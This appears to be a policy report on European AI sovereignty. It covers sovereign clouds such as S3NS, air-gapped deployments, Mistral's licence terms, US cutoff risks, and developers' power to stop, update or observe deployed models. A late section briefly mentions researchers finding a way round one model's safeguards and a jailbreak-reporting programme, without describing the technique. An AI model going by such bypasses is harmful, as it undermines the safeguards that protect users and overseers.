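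S3NS cannot make Google deliver useful updates, although it can reject harmful ones. Alliancy's *Thales et Google Cloud étendent leur cloud « souverain » à l'Allemagne* reports that the Future of Technology Institute, a think tank, has raised this objection to the American companies' sovereign products.

### The models a European operator can offer

In early 2026, customers of S3NS's qualified cloud could not use Gemini, but they could rent Nvidia H100 chips and install a model with published weights, such as Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama or one from the French developer Mistral. Alice & Bob, a French quantum computing company that uses S3NS, found the chips expensive for small jobs because they came in groups of eight.

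S3NS planned to add the basic parts of Vertex AI, Google's platform for building and running AI applications, in the second half of 2026. Patience asked whether these would include Gemini and was told that the catalogue would at first contain only open models, with Gemini added later at an unspecified date. The initial restriction to open models would also exclude Claude and OpenAI's closed models. In its guide, Wavestone expected the range of generative AI services to grow towards 2027.

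The guide suggests developing applications on Google's public cloud while waiting for services to reach S3NS. A ministry could build an automated assistant on the public cloud with harmless test data, then export its code and run it on the qualified platform. Gemini cannot be moved with the code, so a ministry that had tested the assistant with Gemini would have to switch to a model such as Gemma or Llama and repeat its tests, perhaps with worse results.

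Anyone can download Gemma's weights, so Google reveals nothing new when S3NS runs the model. Running Gemini there would put unpublished weights on machines where another company holds the administrator accounts. That may be one reason for the delay, although Patience does not report Google giving it.

OpenAI's models may reach a European operator sooner. In September 2025 SAP and OpenAI announced "OpenAI for Germany", a plan to offer OpenAI's technology to the German public sector through SAP's subsidiary Delos, starting in 2026. A ministry considering the service should ask which model versions it includes, who can replace them, and where the weights run. If the weights run on machines that Delos operates, Delos would control day-to-day access to them. If Delos instead passes prompts to machines run by Microsoft or OpenAI, the ministry would still depend on hosted access from an American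 company.

### Air-gapped systems

Google Distributed Cloud puts Google's software and hardware at the customer's site, and one version runs without a connection to Google or the internet. In April 2025 Google announced that it would bring Gemini to this product, including for air-gapped sites. Capgemini (2026) announced that it will help clients adopt Gemini and other Google AI technologies while protecting classified data. Microsoft's Azure Local can also run disconnected from Microsoft's cloud, but the customer still needs a model whose developer allows installation there.

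An air-gapped installation for the Frankfurt ministry would run on machines in a locked room in the ministry's own building. Ministry staff, or contractors with security clearance, would hold the administrator accounts. Prompts and answers would stay in the building, out of reach of a warrant served on Google.

A careful ministry would test each new version of Gemini on separate machines before installing it, much as S3NS does with Google's other software. Inspecting the weights would reveal little, so the ministry would mostly compare the new model's answers with the old one's. It could also keep the old version, and Google would learn of this only if the ministry told it.

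A US order to cut off service would not immediately affect a disconnected Google system unless its software had an expiry date or needed a new licence. But the system would receive no further updates, and Google's engineers could no longer help with faults.

### Protecting weights from the people who run them

Theft is the most obvious reason for a developer to keep its weights off customers' sites. A thief with a single copy could run the model anywhere without the developer's filters. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had strengthened its internal security to make its weights harder to steal, but it can't enforce those measures in a building somebody else controls.

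Confidential computing, which is supposed to hide a ministry's prompts from a cloud operator, can also give a developer some protection by hiding its model weights from the ministry. The developer encrypts the weights before delivering them. When the machine starts, its processor measures the software it has loaded and signs the result with a secret key built into the chip. If the measurement matches approved software, the developer's system releases the decryption key, and the processor decrypts the weights inside its protected area.

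A developer with a connection to the machine can repeat this check each time the model starts, and can refuse to release the key. In an air-gapped room, the machine cannot contact the developer, so the key or a device that releases it must already be on site. The customer therefore has everything it needs to run the model. It can copy the weights in readable form only by defeating the hardware's tamper protection, and an insider might have months to work on that.

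At S3NS, machines with this kind of protection were awaiting qualification in the first half of 2026. They could make it easier for Google to supply Gemini there, but Google would still have to trust S3NS. S3NS controls the building and the network, and its staff could try physical attacks that an ordinary public cloud customer could not.

A developer that does not trust the hardware can choose its customers carefully, inspect their sites and make them liable for any leak. These measures reduce the risk, but they cannot make a published file secret again.

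A theft could also lead to the cutoff that the customer wanted to avoid. Chavez wants Washington to limit its power to cut off allies but would still allow cutoffs in a few cases, including the theft of model weights.

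## On-premises models sold by European developers

S3NS decides which Google updates to install, but it cannot offer Gemini until Google allows it. A European developer can give a ministry the model itself, and Washington has less direct power over a European company than over Google. The French developer Mistral has built much of its business on this offer. Most of its customers run its models in their own data centres or cloud environments, according to Mistral AI's *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* (2026). Some may rent those cloud environments from Amazon or Microsoft, so the number of on-premises installations could be much smaller.

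### What a customer can install

Mistral publishes the weights of several models for anyone to download. It released Mistral Small 4 in March 2026 under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that permanently allows free use, modification and resale (Mistral AI, *Introducing Mistral Small 4*, 2026). The larger Mistral Large 3 has the same licence (Mistral AI, *Mistral 3*).

The terms for Mistral's flagship, Large 4, are stricter. Mistral released its weights on 29 October 2026, three weeks after offering hosted access to a preview. news.at's *Mistral Large 4* reports that users may train the model further and use it commercially, but need a separate commercial licence to offer it to others as a service. The Frankfurt ministry could therefore run Large 4 for its own staff without paying Mistral. S3NS would need the separate licence to sell access, and a government computing centre that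 charges other departments might need one too.

Mistral supplies some other models only under a commercial licence. It also sells software to use with its models, including AI Studio for building applications and the chat assistant Le Chat Enterprise. Customers can install the assistant on their own machines, with "all data and processing remaining inside your infrastructure", according to Mistral AI's *Is le Chat Enterprise only SaaS*. Mistral AI's *Mistral x Cloudera* announces a version for fully air-gapped sites, which runs on the data platform of Cloudera, an American software company.

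A ministry that wants only a model can avoid most of this software. Mistral AI's *Self-Deployment* recommends running the weights with vLLM, an open-source program that loads a model and answers requests. The ministry's engineers can check vLLM's code for a shutdown command.

The ministry would have to do much of the maintenance itself. Under its terms for copies on customers' machines, Mistral AI (2026) offers general advice on configuration, and customers are responsible for setting up their own equipment and fixing any problems with it. Mistral also sells help from its engineers with adapting models to an institution's documents and connecting them to its systems.

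### Whether Mistral can stop an installed copy

Models under a commercial licence come with a licence key, which the developer could in principle use to switch them off. OVHcloud's *Reference Architecture* describes how to install one such model, a 2025 version of Mistral Large, on OVHcloud's machines. The customer gets the key and a password from Mistral's website, logs in to Mistral's private software store and runs a program that uses the key to download the weights to the customer's own storage. The command that later starts the model does not include the key, so the key seems to control delivery and not use. Mistral's own program for running the model could still contain a licence check.

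The customer's dependence on that program is less obvious. The program also comes from Mistral's private store, and OVHcloud's platform fetches it when the customer starts the service. If Mistral cancelled the customer's password, a running copy would probably keep working, but the customer might not be able to restart it after a fault. The customer can avoid this by keeping its own copy.

Mistral says it has no technical access to these installations. Under Mistral AI's *Partner-served deployment terms* (2026), which cover models bought through cloud companies and resellers, the company watermarks the weights it hands over so that it can trace a leaked copy. Mistral says in the terms that the watermark does not let it access or use the copy.

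Mistral's contractual power is much greater. Under the same terms, it may suspend or end a customer's access if the customer breaks the terms or doesn't pay, if the law requires it, or if continued use could harm anyone. When the agreement ends, the customer must stop using the model, destroy every copy on its own machines within seven days, including versions it has adapted, and certify that it has done so. A ministry that had spent a year training a Mistral model on its own files would have to delete the result. Mistral couldn't delete it remotely, though, so if the ministry refused, the company would have to sue in Paris.

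The agreement also ends automatically if the customer's contract with the cloud company or reseller ends. Suppose the ministry licensed a Mistral model through an American cloud company, installed it on its own servers, and was then sanctioned by the United States. The cloud company would have to end its contract, and the ministry would lose the legal right to run the model. The servers would keep working, and Mistral could offer a new licence directly, but the ministry would have a week to arrange one. Buying from Mistral or a European reseller would remove this risk, as would using a model under Apache 2.0.

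### What Mistral learns about the copy

Customers whose subscription limits their use must email Mistral a quarterly count of, for example, users or pages processed, which suggests that the software does not report those numbers automatically. But the terms also let Mistral compile statistics from "usage and operational data", including performance measurements, without explaining how it would collect that data from a customer's machines. A ministry with a connected installation therefore has reason to check what the software sends out.

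Mistral may also inspect the customer once a year, with ten working days' notice, and the customer must give Mistral access to its premises and computer systems. This is awkward for a ministry that chose an on-premises model to keep outsiders away from its files. The terms for resellers' customers are milder, with thirty working days' notice and an independent auditor bound by professional secrecy. A large public customer could presumably negotiate similar protection.

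Mistral is much less able to detect misuse of an installed copy than of a model it hosts. Mistral AI's *Additional Terms* (2025) provide for automated monitoring only when Mistral hosts the model. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, notes that Mistral's usage policy does not apply to copies that customers or partners host. Customers must still obey the law and their contracts. Those who buy through partners may switch off the filters Mistral supplies for some products, but then they alone are responsible for the model's answers.

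### Updates and safety withdrawals

In OVHcloud's procedure, the customer updates a model by repeating the download under the new version's name. Mistral does not install the new version, and a customer that does nothing keeps the old one. Mistral must give at least six months' notice before discontinuing a product sold through partners.

The *Additional Terms* go further for models with "systemic risk", the EU AI Act's category for the most powerful general-purpose models. Mistral may withdraw such a model if it reasonably decides that the risk has become unacceptable, but must try to offer a replacement. Customers must report serious incidents to Mistral within 48 hours and cooperate reasonably if Mistral asks them to adopt a safety measure. Mistral could use this clause to ask the Frankfurt ministry to add a new filter, but the ministry's staff would have to install it.

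Someone who downloads published weights without signing a contract has not agreed to these duties, and Mistral may not know who that person is. This could matter for Large 4 because Mistral acknowledges that the model could make real cyberattacks easier. According to news.at, the company's documents do not make clear whether Large 4 is in the systemic-risk category.

### Independence as a selling point

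Mistral AI's *Announcing AI for Citizens* (July 2025) warns governments about technologies "subject to control and regulation by superpowers" and recommends self-hosting "for full control". A company white paper on European AI policy similarly describes Europe as "vulnerable to extra-territorial controls" because it relies on foreign digital infrastructure. In the foreword, chief executive Arthur Mensch writes that "controlling our AI and infrastructure is not optional".

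Mistral AI kept to this theme after the June 2026 order. In an August post, the company argued that every country must control the models it uses and choose where they run. In October, its *Mistral Large 4 (Le Chonk) is now open weight* promised institutions "the power to own, customize, and control their AI".

Much of this marketing combines a promise about where data is kept with a promise about who can stop the service. Mistral AI's *Sovereign AI for public institutions*, for example, offers to keep public data "within your security and jurisdictional boundaries". A model that Mistral hosts in Europe can largely satisfy that promise, although Mistral allows limited data transfers to subcontractors outside Europe. Mistral could still switch the model off.

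Only a customer that holds the weights can be sure that its supplier cannot switch the model off, and the supplier's nationality matters little. The Frankfurt ministry would be just as safe from a remote shutdown if it ran Google's Gemma or a Chinese model on its own disconnected machines. Mistral itself announced in August that it would host GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

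A developer's nationality matters more for access to new versions of a model than for use of the version already installed. The US government could order Google to stop supplying new models to Germany, but it would have to pressure Mistral, a French company, indirectly, such as by restricting its supply of chips.

Mistral also has a commercial interest in the argument. In its white paper, the company asks the EU to favour European-controlled companies in public purchasing for strategic sectors, including AI, and Mistral would be one of the main beneficiaries. Public bodies could still buy from elsewhere if there was no suitable European alternative, an urgent public interest required it, or they needed compatibility with existing systems.

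### Public customers

In July 2025 Mistral said it was already working with governments, armed forces and other public bodies in countries including France, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Switzerland. That December the French armed forces signed a framework agreement with the company. Such an agreement sets the terms for later orders, so it does not show how many copies of Mistral's models the forces have installed.

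Mistral claims public-sector customers in more than 20 countries, including the government of Luxembourg and a French ministry. Because it sells hosted access as well as on-premises models, it's unclear from the list how many of these customers could keep their service running without the company. Adoption can be slow even with political support. Raconteur, a British business publication, says France's plans to use Mistral models in some government services have reportedly been delayed.

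### American partners and foreign money

Mistral sells its models through Microsoft, Google and Amazon while urging Europeans to depend less on American technology. Raconteur sees this as normal for a company that still needs the businesses it hopes to displace. It also warns that customers who build their tools around an American cloud may find it hard to leave. Microsoft says customers can export the weights of Mistral Large 3 and run the model on their own premises. That makes leaving easier, although they would still have to move the applications they had built around the model.

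French buyers have a domestic alternative in Outscale, which offers Mistral's AI Studio and Le Chat Enterprise on infrastructure with the SecNumCloud 3.2 qualification. The infrastructure's qualification alone does not make the AI service qualified.

Mistral's own contracts can also bind customers to American law. According to ConductAtlas' *Mistral AI Commercial Terms*, the September 2026 version of the terms requires customers to follow all "applicable" export controls and sanctions, including those of the United States. A German ministry could argue that American sanctions do not apply to it, but the International Criminal Court would want to settle whether they apply to it before signing.

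Mistral also relies on American hardware. *Mistral Large 4* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the company trained the model on 3,800 Nvidia chips in its own European data centres. Customers need Nvidia hardware as well. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) states that the compressed version runs on four of Nvidia's recent B200 or B300 chips. An American export ban on chips would therefore make it harder for Mistral to train a successor.

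Foreign investment looks like a smaller problem, at least judging by the latest round. In September 2026 Mistral raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion, in a round led by Samsung Electronics of South Korea. The investors in that round therefore together bought at most about a seventh of the company, far from a majority.

### How far behind the models are

Mistral's own launch material includes one measure of the gap between its Large 4 model and the best American models. In tests published on 29 October 2026, graders working for Surge Code compared pairs of answers to programming tasks without knowing which model wrote each answer. They preferred Large 4 to two leading Chinese models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, 64% of the time, but preferred it to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 only 22% of the time. Mistral had no reason to exaggerate this loss, but the test covers only programming,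 and a preference for one answer doesn't mean the other was useless.

Among models with published weights, Large 4 is near the top but not clearly first. It scored 41% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests whether a model can complete programming tasks on the command line, against 40% for GLM-5.3. On an index in Mistral's own launch post that tests finding and repairing software flaws, Large 4 scored 51%, behind two Chinese models at 56% and 57%, although Mistral told reporters it was the strongest open model for cyber defence. The best Chinese models with published weights also lead it on a broader index of general ability, according to news.at.

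How much it matters to use a weaker model depends on the task. The European Patent Office uses Mistral's text-recognition technology to transcribe patents in minutes, a task that used to take five days. A model that is better at programming would add little there. A ministry that wants a model to find flaws in its networks has more to lose by choosing a weaker one.

A ministry that doesn't update its installed copy also falls behind. Three weeks of extra training raised Large 4's score on Terminal-Bench from 28% to 41%, and a customer gets such gains only by installing the new version.

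### Depending on Mistral instead

Mistral is still a foreign supplier to the Frankfurt ministry. French or EU authorities could order it to stop serving a customer, and its terms for partners' customers allow it to suspend access to comply with the law. Most German officials would worry much less about this than about an order from Washington, since France and Germany are both bound by EU law and its courts. But they would still depend on a company with its own commercial interests.

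According to ConductAtlas, Mistral used to let business customers who objected to a significant change in its terms keep the old ones for up to twelve months. Since 25 September 2026, they have generally had to accept the new terms or stop using the products before the change takes effect. A ministry with an individually negotiated contract might be better protected.

Models under Apache 2.0 leave the customer least dependent on Mistral. If Mistral raised its prices, changed owners or closed, the ministry could keep running Small 4 or Large 3 and hire any competent company to maintain the software around it. The ministry would have to find another developer if it wanted a better model.

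## Whether ownership rules would protect Europe from a cutoff

SecNumCloud and the upper levels of CADA both exclude companies under American control from some public work. The reasoning is that an American company must obey American orders, and no contract can release it from that duty, so essential services should come from companies that the US government cannot command.

### The argument in the Commission's and France's terms

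Propp reports that when CADA appeared, Commission President von der Leyen said Europe could not risk relying on foreign technology for its hospitals, power grids and other services. CADA's memorandum identifies two legal risks from American providers: the CLOUD Act could compel them to disclose data, and US sanctions could disrupt their services.

France reached its position by examining the companies' assurances one at a time. Amazon promises customers of its European Sovereign Cloud twelve months' notice before it ends a service. The Assemblée nationale's *Rapport fait au nom de la commission d’enquête sur les dépendances structurelles* (2026), from the inquiry that questioned the three hyperscalers in May, objects that such a clause could be invalid if it obstructed a presidential order. Google promises customers of its ordinary cloud access to its code if it has to interrupt service.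 Its representative admitted that using the code would not be simple, and few customers employ engineers who could do it. Amazon also said its European cloud could keep working if Europe were cut off from the rest of the world. The inquiry replied that Amazon's duty to obey US orders comes from its ownership, however well it separates its machines.

On access to data, the inquiry concluded that the only real guarantee is a provider subject solely to European law. Strubel, ANSSI's director, told the deputies that technology alone cannot protect against a kill switch either, so buyers have to consider a provider's nationality. But he warned against judging providers by nationality alone, because the whole supply chain matters.

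The first two steps of the argument are sound. American companies have to obey US government orders, as the June 2026 order showed, and a contract can at best delay their compliance. The claim that a European owner is beyond Washington's reach is less certain.

### European companies that comply anyway

Some of the best evidence against the last step comes from the French inquiry. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, has been under American sanctions since August 2025. He testified that two French insurers, AXA and MSH International, stopped reimbursing his medical expenses without telling him. He had incurred the expenses in Europe, no payment was in dollars, and no American company was involved. He thought the insurers did not want to risk their American business.

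They had some reason to be nervous. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas paid $8.9 billion in penalties for evading American embargoes. That case involved dollar transactions, which gave American authorities a legal basis to act that they lacked with Guillou's doctor's bills. But a company with a large American business may not want to test whether that difference would protect it.

Both insurers would presumably have passed a European ownership test. CADA's test is whether foreign control obliges a provider to apply another country's sanctions, and nothing obliged these companies to do so. A hospital choosing a cloud provider might learn more about the risk of a cutoff from how much the provider earns in the United States.

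Foreign courts can also reach European-owned companies that do business in their countries. *Build AI, Don't Block Access* (Barczentewicz, 2026) describes a case in which an Ontario court upheld an order for OVHcloud to disclose subscriber data stored in France, Britain and Australia. OVHcloud's appeal was still undecided in early 2026. The case concerns data disclosure, so it offers little direct evidence about cutoffs, but it undermines the idea that a European headquarters gives a company immunity from foreign law.

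The EU's 1996 blocking regulation forbids European companies to comply with listed foreign sanctions and lets them claim compensation for the damage those sanctions cause. The Commission could add the sanctions against the court's staff to the list. France, Belgium and Slovenia want it to, but other governments fear retaliation, such as higher American tariffs. Opponents also say the regulation would subject companies to conflicting laws, while French diplomats think companies could use it as a defence in American courts. Propp judges that the regulation has not been notably effective, even after the EU extended it in 2018 to American sanctions on Iran.

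### American parts in a European service

The main objection to ownership rules is that a European company can own a service but be unable to run it for long without American suppliers. Chavez writes that "the switch follows American inputs", the inputs being chips, software, models, updates and support.

S3NS, for example, depends on Google software and Nvidia chips. Patience reports that the company revises its 18-month plan for new services every six months in coordination with Google's product planning. The Commission seems to accept that ownership alone is not enough to prevent a cutoff. In its April 2026 cloud tender, it gave three of the four winners a grade for services that "cannot be blocked by a non-EU third party", and gave a lower grade to the fourth, which relies on S3NS.

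Chips are the hardest input to replace. Many of the best AI chips come from certain production lines at the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Barczentewicz cites estimates by SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, that AI accounts for about 60% of these lines' output in 2026 and should account for 86% in 2027. TSMC needs years to build the specialised factory space to expand production, and the fast memory that AI chips need is also scarce. European money could not ease these shortages before 2028.

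A chip embargo would do its damage over years and the loss of security fixes over weeks or months, but a hosted model can disappear within hours, as Fable 5 did. Ownership rules protect best against the sudden loss of a model, so their value depends considerably on how long a European operator could keep running its systems without security fixes.

### How long a cloud could run without updates

Google designed the cloud that S3NS operates to run for up to twelve months if it is cut off from Google. The figure is Google's, as reported in *Sovereignty as an SRE problem* (Beckett, 2026), an account by an engineer who worked on the project at Google from 2023 to 2026. It is a design goal, and S3NS has never had to run the cloud disconnected for that long.

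The goal is difficult, Beckett explains, because Google's own operators work close to the people who wrote the software, and their written instructions left out things a newcomer in Paris would not know. To find the gaps, his team stood in for S3NS's future operators, responding to the same alarms with the same instructions and telling the developers whenever something was missing. This raised the share of incidents that S3NS could handle alone. But deep changes, he writes, "still come from the people who wrote the code". If cut off, S3NS might well last a year, provided nothing broke that needed such a change.

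Damien Lucas, who runs the French provider Scaleway, does not believe that a cloud could run for twelve months without updates. He told the inquiry that Scaleway installs 72 updates a day, many of which fix security flaws. To go a year without them, he said, a cloud would need either incredible technology or advance knowledge of every flaw anyone will discover. Lucas competes with S3NS, but Strubel confirmed that daily updates are normal for any complex system.

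Microsoft's Philippe Limantour thought that, without updates, the risks would take a matter of half-years to become really serious, because an attack usually requires ten or twenty small steps and blocking any one of them stops it. Cyrielle Chatelain, the inquiry's rapporteur, was not convinced. The *Synthèse rapport commission d’enquête numérique*, a summary on her website, calls it hardly credible that a provider could stay acceptably secure for several quarters without updates.

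Strubel was the most pessimistic, saying the situation would "quickly become untenable" if Europe as a whole lost updates to American or Chinese technology. Researchers publish about 50,000 new software flaws a year, and the number has been growing by 18% annually. He said attackers exploit a third of them on the day of publication. That would be more than 16,000 a year, so he may have meant a third of the flaws that are ever exploited. Either way, an operator without fixes would face some attacks immediately.

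These witnesses were partly answering different questions, since a cloud can keep running for a year but be unsafe for most of that time. Limantour and Lucas also have products to sell, and none of the estimates is based on a published test.

Even less is known about Delos, the German operator of Microsoft's software. Delos Cloud (2025) announced an agreement with Microsoft to keep its business going if sanctions restrict Microsoft's cloud services in Europe, and an alliance with Bleu for crises. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft and SAP sign deal to keep EU cloud running*, the two operators are planning for "extreme scenarios" such as military conflict or cyberattacks. They could lend each other engineers, but both run Microsoft's software, so they would lack the same fixes. Delos has not said how long it could operate without them. For Bleu, the only figure is LeMagIT's unsourced estimate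 of six to twelve months.

An air-gapped installation should stay safe for longer, since attackers cannot reach it over the internet and would need an insider or an infected file that somebody carried in. There is no official estimate of how long, and the licence may expire before the installation becomes insecure. Directions on Microsoft (2026), from a firm that analyses Microsoft's products, notes that earlier versions of Azure Local had to contact Microsoft every 90 days to keep their support and functions. In February 2026, Microsoft released a version that can run fully disconnected and announced support for large AI models in the same conditions (Microsoft, 2026). Customers need Microsoft's permission to run it disconnected, and they pay by subscription, which a US order could force Microsoft to end.

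### The model outlasts the software around it

A model's weights do not wear out, so the same file on the same machine will summarise a document as well in a year as it does today. The model will have no information about events since its training, but users can partly make up for that by putting recent documents into their prompts.

Unlike the weights, the software around them needs regular security fixes. The operating system, the database and the program that receives prompts contain flaws that nobody has found yet, so a copy cut off from its supplier becomes easier to attack with each fix it misses.

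If the supplier of the cloud software stopped sending fixes, the sensible response would be to move the weights to machines that still received fixes. A European provider could do this fairly easily with published weights by loading them into an open-source program such as vLLM and continuing to patch it. Moving a closed model may be impossible if its developer has encrypted the weights and tied the key to approved software. The protection that persuades a developer to release its weights to a European operator could therefore also keep them on software that no longer gets fixes.

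### An illustration: a hospital on the day of an order

In a hypothetical case, a French public hospital uses a closed American model to summarise patients' records. The model runs on a French-owned cloud that, like S3NS, is built on an American supplier's software. The US government then forbids American companies from supplying software, updates or support to French public hospitals or to anyone who serves them.

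On the first day of the cutoff, the hospital's model still produces summaries because the weights are on French machines, French staff hold the administrator accounts, and the American supplier has no approved way to switch anything off. If the hospital had used the same model on the supplier's own cloud, it would have lost access that day.

A cutoff would still disrupt the hospital. The Paris public hospital group, AP-HP, uses software from Microsoft, Oracle and VMware, according to the *Synthèse*, and other hospitals probably do much the same. Programs on the hospital's own servers would keep working, but any email or files hosted by an American company could disappear. Doctors might still be able to use the AI model but not email its summaries. Meanwhile, the cloud company's lawyers would be checking whether its software licence allowed it to continue operating.

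After one month, the cloud would have missed about 2,000 updates if it needed as many as Scaleway does. Its engineers could close off the parts most exposed to the internet and, if they had kept a copy of the source code, try to repair the worst flaws themselves. The hospital could limit the model to its internal network and start testing a replacement, perhaps one of Mistral's. The hospital might not need a replacement, because an order as short as the one in June would already be over.

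After one year, the cloud would have missed about 26,000 updates and reached the end of the period Google designed for. Some chips would have failed, and the cloud would struggle to meet ANSSI's requirement for maintenance contracts. The model would still write the same summaries, but a prudent hospital would have moved its records somewhere safer months earlier.

A year is not long for such a move. In 2023 France's data protection authority and its courts accepted that only Microsoft could run the country's Health Data Hub, a store of medical data for research. The government did not begin moving it to a French provider until February 2026. Much of that delay was political, and a hospital would hurry in an emergency, but it would be competing for help with every other hospital in the country.

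In this case, European control means the service declines over months instead of stopping within hours, mostly because the weights, machines and administrators are in France. French ownership matters because no parent company in the United States can order those administrators to stop.

### Limits that bind Washington

Chavez thinks ownership rules could take years and cost Europe billions of euros for an uncertain return. The US government holds the power to cut off a service, so in his view only that government can limit that power.

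Under his proposal, Washington could cut off an ally only on specific grounds, such as evading sanctions, passing technology to banned users or a serious security breach. It would normally have to give notice, name the law it was using and let the ally fix the problem first. A full cutoff would be a last resort, and AI systems behind essential public services would keep running even then. An order aimed at a whole model, like the one in June, could be no broader than needed to address the concern. The French hospital would keep both its model and updates, which no ownership rule can ensure.

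Washington could start by writing these limits into deals under the American AI Exports Program, which gives diplomatic and financial support to selected exports. Chavez suggests piloting this in a few European projects aimed at CADA's higher levels. If American services with such guarantees still could not qualify, he argues, the levels would be industrial policy rather than a measure of sovereignty.

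The weakness is that a government can take back its promises. Chavez himself cites President Biden's 2023 order that AI developers share safety test results, which President Trump revoked on his first day back in office. A government can quickly withdraw a restraint in an executive order or an export deal, while the laws that permit cutoffs are permanent. Chavez therefore wants Congress to write the limits into law eventually. That would be much stronger, although a future government could still read the emergency exception broadly.

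He also cites satellite navigation. The United States stopped deliberately degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000, and in 2007 it committed to building future satellites without the ability to do so. The second step is more reassuring because it removed the capability. A European buyer could reasonably ask for the same with AI, which means holding the weights.

### Contracts and trade threats

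Paul Röttger would instead secure access to American models through contracts and trade threats. If he is right that Europe cannot match the best of these models, a hospital that wants one has to get it from an American company, and Europe has to deter a cutoff by making sure it would hurt American interests.

Europe has some leverage because it provides roughly a third of the big American technology companies' revenue, according to the French inquiry. De Bilbao, Microsoft's president in France, said it would be "suicidal" for the company to use a kill switch, given how much it is investing in Europe. She also pointed out that Microsoft is not the US government. This limits Europe's leverage, because the companies that would lose the most from a cutoff do not decide whether one happens.

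A trade threat works only if Washington takes it seriously, and the blocking regulation is a discouraging precedent. Several member states would not use even that law to protect the court's judges because they feared American tariffs. The EU might be more willing to act if its hospitals were losing service. But trade disputes take months, so the threat is useful mainly for preventing an order and would do little for a hospital in the first weeks after one.

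### The price of exclusion

Barczentewicz works for the International Center for Law & Economics, a research group that takes money from companies on both sides of such debates. He warns that excluding American providers would hurt Europeans, and calls it "self-rationing with better branding". The best closed models are available only from their developers and a few large partners. A firm barred from using them would have to compete against foreign rivals that could.

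Moving to European clouds would not make up for the loss. SemiAnalysis ranks companies that rent out clusters of AI chips, and only three based in the EU appear in its top three tiers. One of them, Nebius, is a remnant of the Russian company Yandex. OVHcloud is in the bottom category. Rental chips are also scarce, and the hourly price of an H100 rose from $1.70 to $2.35 between October 2025 and March 2026.

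His warning applies most strongly to companies that train new models. By the figures he cites, training costs about 15% more on a third-tier cluster than on a second-tier one, but running a finished model costs less than 1% more. He accepts that restrictions would cost much less where a smaller model with published weights is good enough. Summarising hospital records may well be such a task.

He also wrote in May 2026, before the Commission published CADA, and opposed a blanket rule that would cover ordinary businesses. CADA as proposed binds public buyers, and American companies could probably still compete for most of their contracts. His warning would apply more strongly if Parliament's negotiators extended the higher levels to private companies in critical sectors.

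His paper compares a restricted Europe with one that has steady access to the best models, but after the June order a few weeks later, nobody in Europe had access to two of them for almost three weeks. A government has to weigh the certain disadvantage of using a weaker model every day against the risk of suddenly losing a stronger one, and the answer will differ between an emergency ward and an office that drafts press releases.

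### The American response

By late June 2026, the US government had said little in public about CADA. Propp reported that American cloud companies had complained privately to the Commerce Department, which had quietly begun talking to its European counterparts. The American ambassador to the EU had repeatedly attacked two other European technology laws as unfair to American companies, but Washington had not retaliated over either. Propp took this as a tentative sign that CADA might not start a trade fight.

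American critics often call such rules disguised protectionism, and Chavez agrees that some of them are. Heiber (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, argues that Europe should rely on American clouds because the United States relies on European companies for its own security. Leonardo DRS is the only developer of key components for the US Navy's ballistic missile submarines, and Thales supplies electronic covers for American passports and the cryptographic systems behind them. Heiber adds that a company's nationality alone should not exclude it.

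Foreign companies can qualify for the highest level of FedRAMP, the American government's grading system for cloud services, according to Propp, but CADA's level 4 would be closed to them. European governments also have some of the powers they complain about. At least once, EU sanctions led an American cloud company to suspend service to a customer outside the EU.

But most of Heiber's examples are goods. Unlike a submarine component whose maker receives an order from Rome, a cloud service can stop working the day its provider receives a government order. His principle is also closer to CADA than he suggests, because an American-owned provider could still reach level 2 by showing that its owner cannot interrupt the service. The protectionism charge fits levels 3 and 4 better, because they exclude foreign-controlled companies even if those companies could show the same thing, and would reserve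 about a tenth of public demand for European companies and any recognised partners.

### Several European developers

European investment is the only remedy that both supporters and opponents of ownership rules want. Barczentewicz wants the EU to speed up permits for data centres, expand the electricity grid and deepen its capital markets. He doubts that restrictions help with any of this, because they make scarce computing power harder for European developers to use. Supporters reply that a new provider needs customers, and that public contracts are the quickest way to get them.

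Matthias Hein's argument for several developers is stronger than the argument for a single champion. If Mistral failed, changed owners or stopped publishing its weights, a hospital that had left an American supplier would need another alternative. Competition would also give the hospital some influence over price and terms.

Jonas Geiping's objections about data centres and electricity bear on how quickly new models could be built. He says German power generation has fallen back to its 1985 level. New developers would also compete for the same scarce chips. A programme begun in 2026 could hardly produce several competitive models before CADA's levels bind public buyers in late 2028. The hospitals using those models would probably still run them on Nvidia hardware.

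## What a foreign developer can still stop or update

Competitive European models are years away at best, so many European offices will keep running American ones. The developers may need to stop or fix those copies for reasons unrelated to the US government, such as a faulty safeguard. Whether they can depends on who operates the machines and on a few features of the product.

### Stopping, updating and observing

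Stop power is the practical ability to make a deployed copy stop running. Suspending one customer's account is a weaker measure because the copy keeps serving everyone else. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing models after their release, proposes that providers document separately how they slow down a suspicious user, suspend a customer, retire a model version and, in a catastrophe, shut down the whole platform.

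Even a complete stop does not undo what the copy has already done. If the Frankfurt ministry's model had been biased and had helped assess grant applications for a year, the resulting decisions would stand after the shutdown. *AI Debris* (2026) therefore treats withdrawal as a process that includes tracing and correcting a system's past effects.

Update power is the practical ability to replace or alter a deployed copy or the safeguards around it. The developer has update power over the Frankfurt copy only if it can get a fix installed there, not merely publish one.

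A third power is observation power, the practical ability to see how people use a deployed copy in enough detail to notice misuse or failure. Without it, a developer may not know that a copy needs stopping or fixing. Prompts and answers would provide enough detail, and a record of blocked requests might, but a monthly count of users would not.

A developer can learn of a flaw without observing how its model is used. Amazon's researchers found the way round Fable 5's safeguards in June, and Anthropic has since set up a programme for outside researchers to report others. But a developer that cannot observe the Frankfurt copy will not know whether anybody there is exploiting the flaw. Anthropic plans to rate jailbreaks by severity and to start deploying countermeasures immediately against the worst, such as any that attackers are already using to cripple power grids or banks. If the attackers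 were using a copy that Anthropic could not observe, it would have to hear about the attack from somebody else.

### What a developer can do, may do and must do

A developer may be technically able to shut down a copy of its model without having the right to. If it does so while the ministry is paying its bills and following the terms, the shutdown will work, but the developer will probably owe damages.

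Mistral's terms require its partners' customers to destroy their copies of the files when the agreement ends, but Mistral cannot delete those copies itself.

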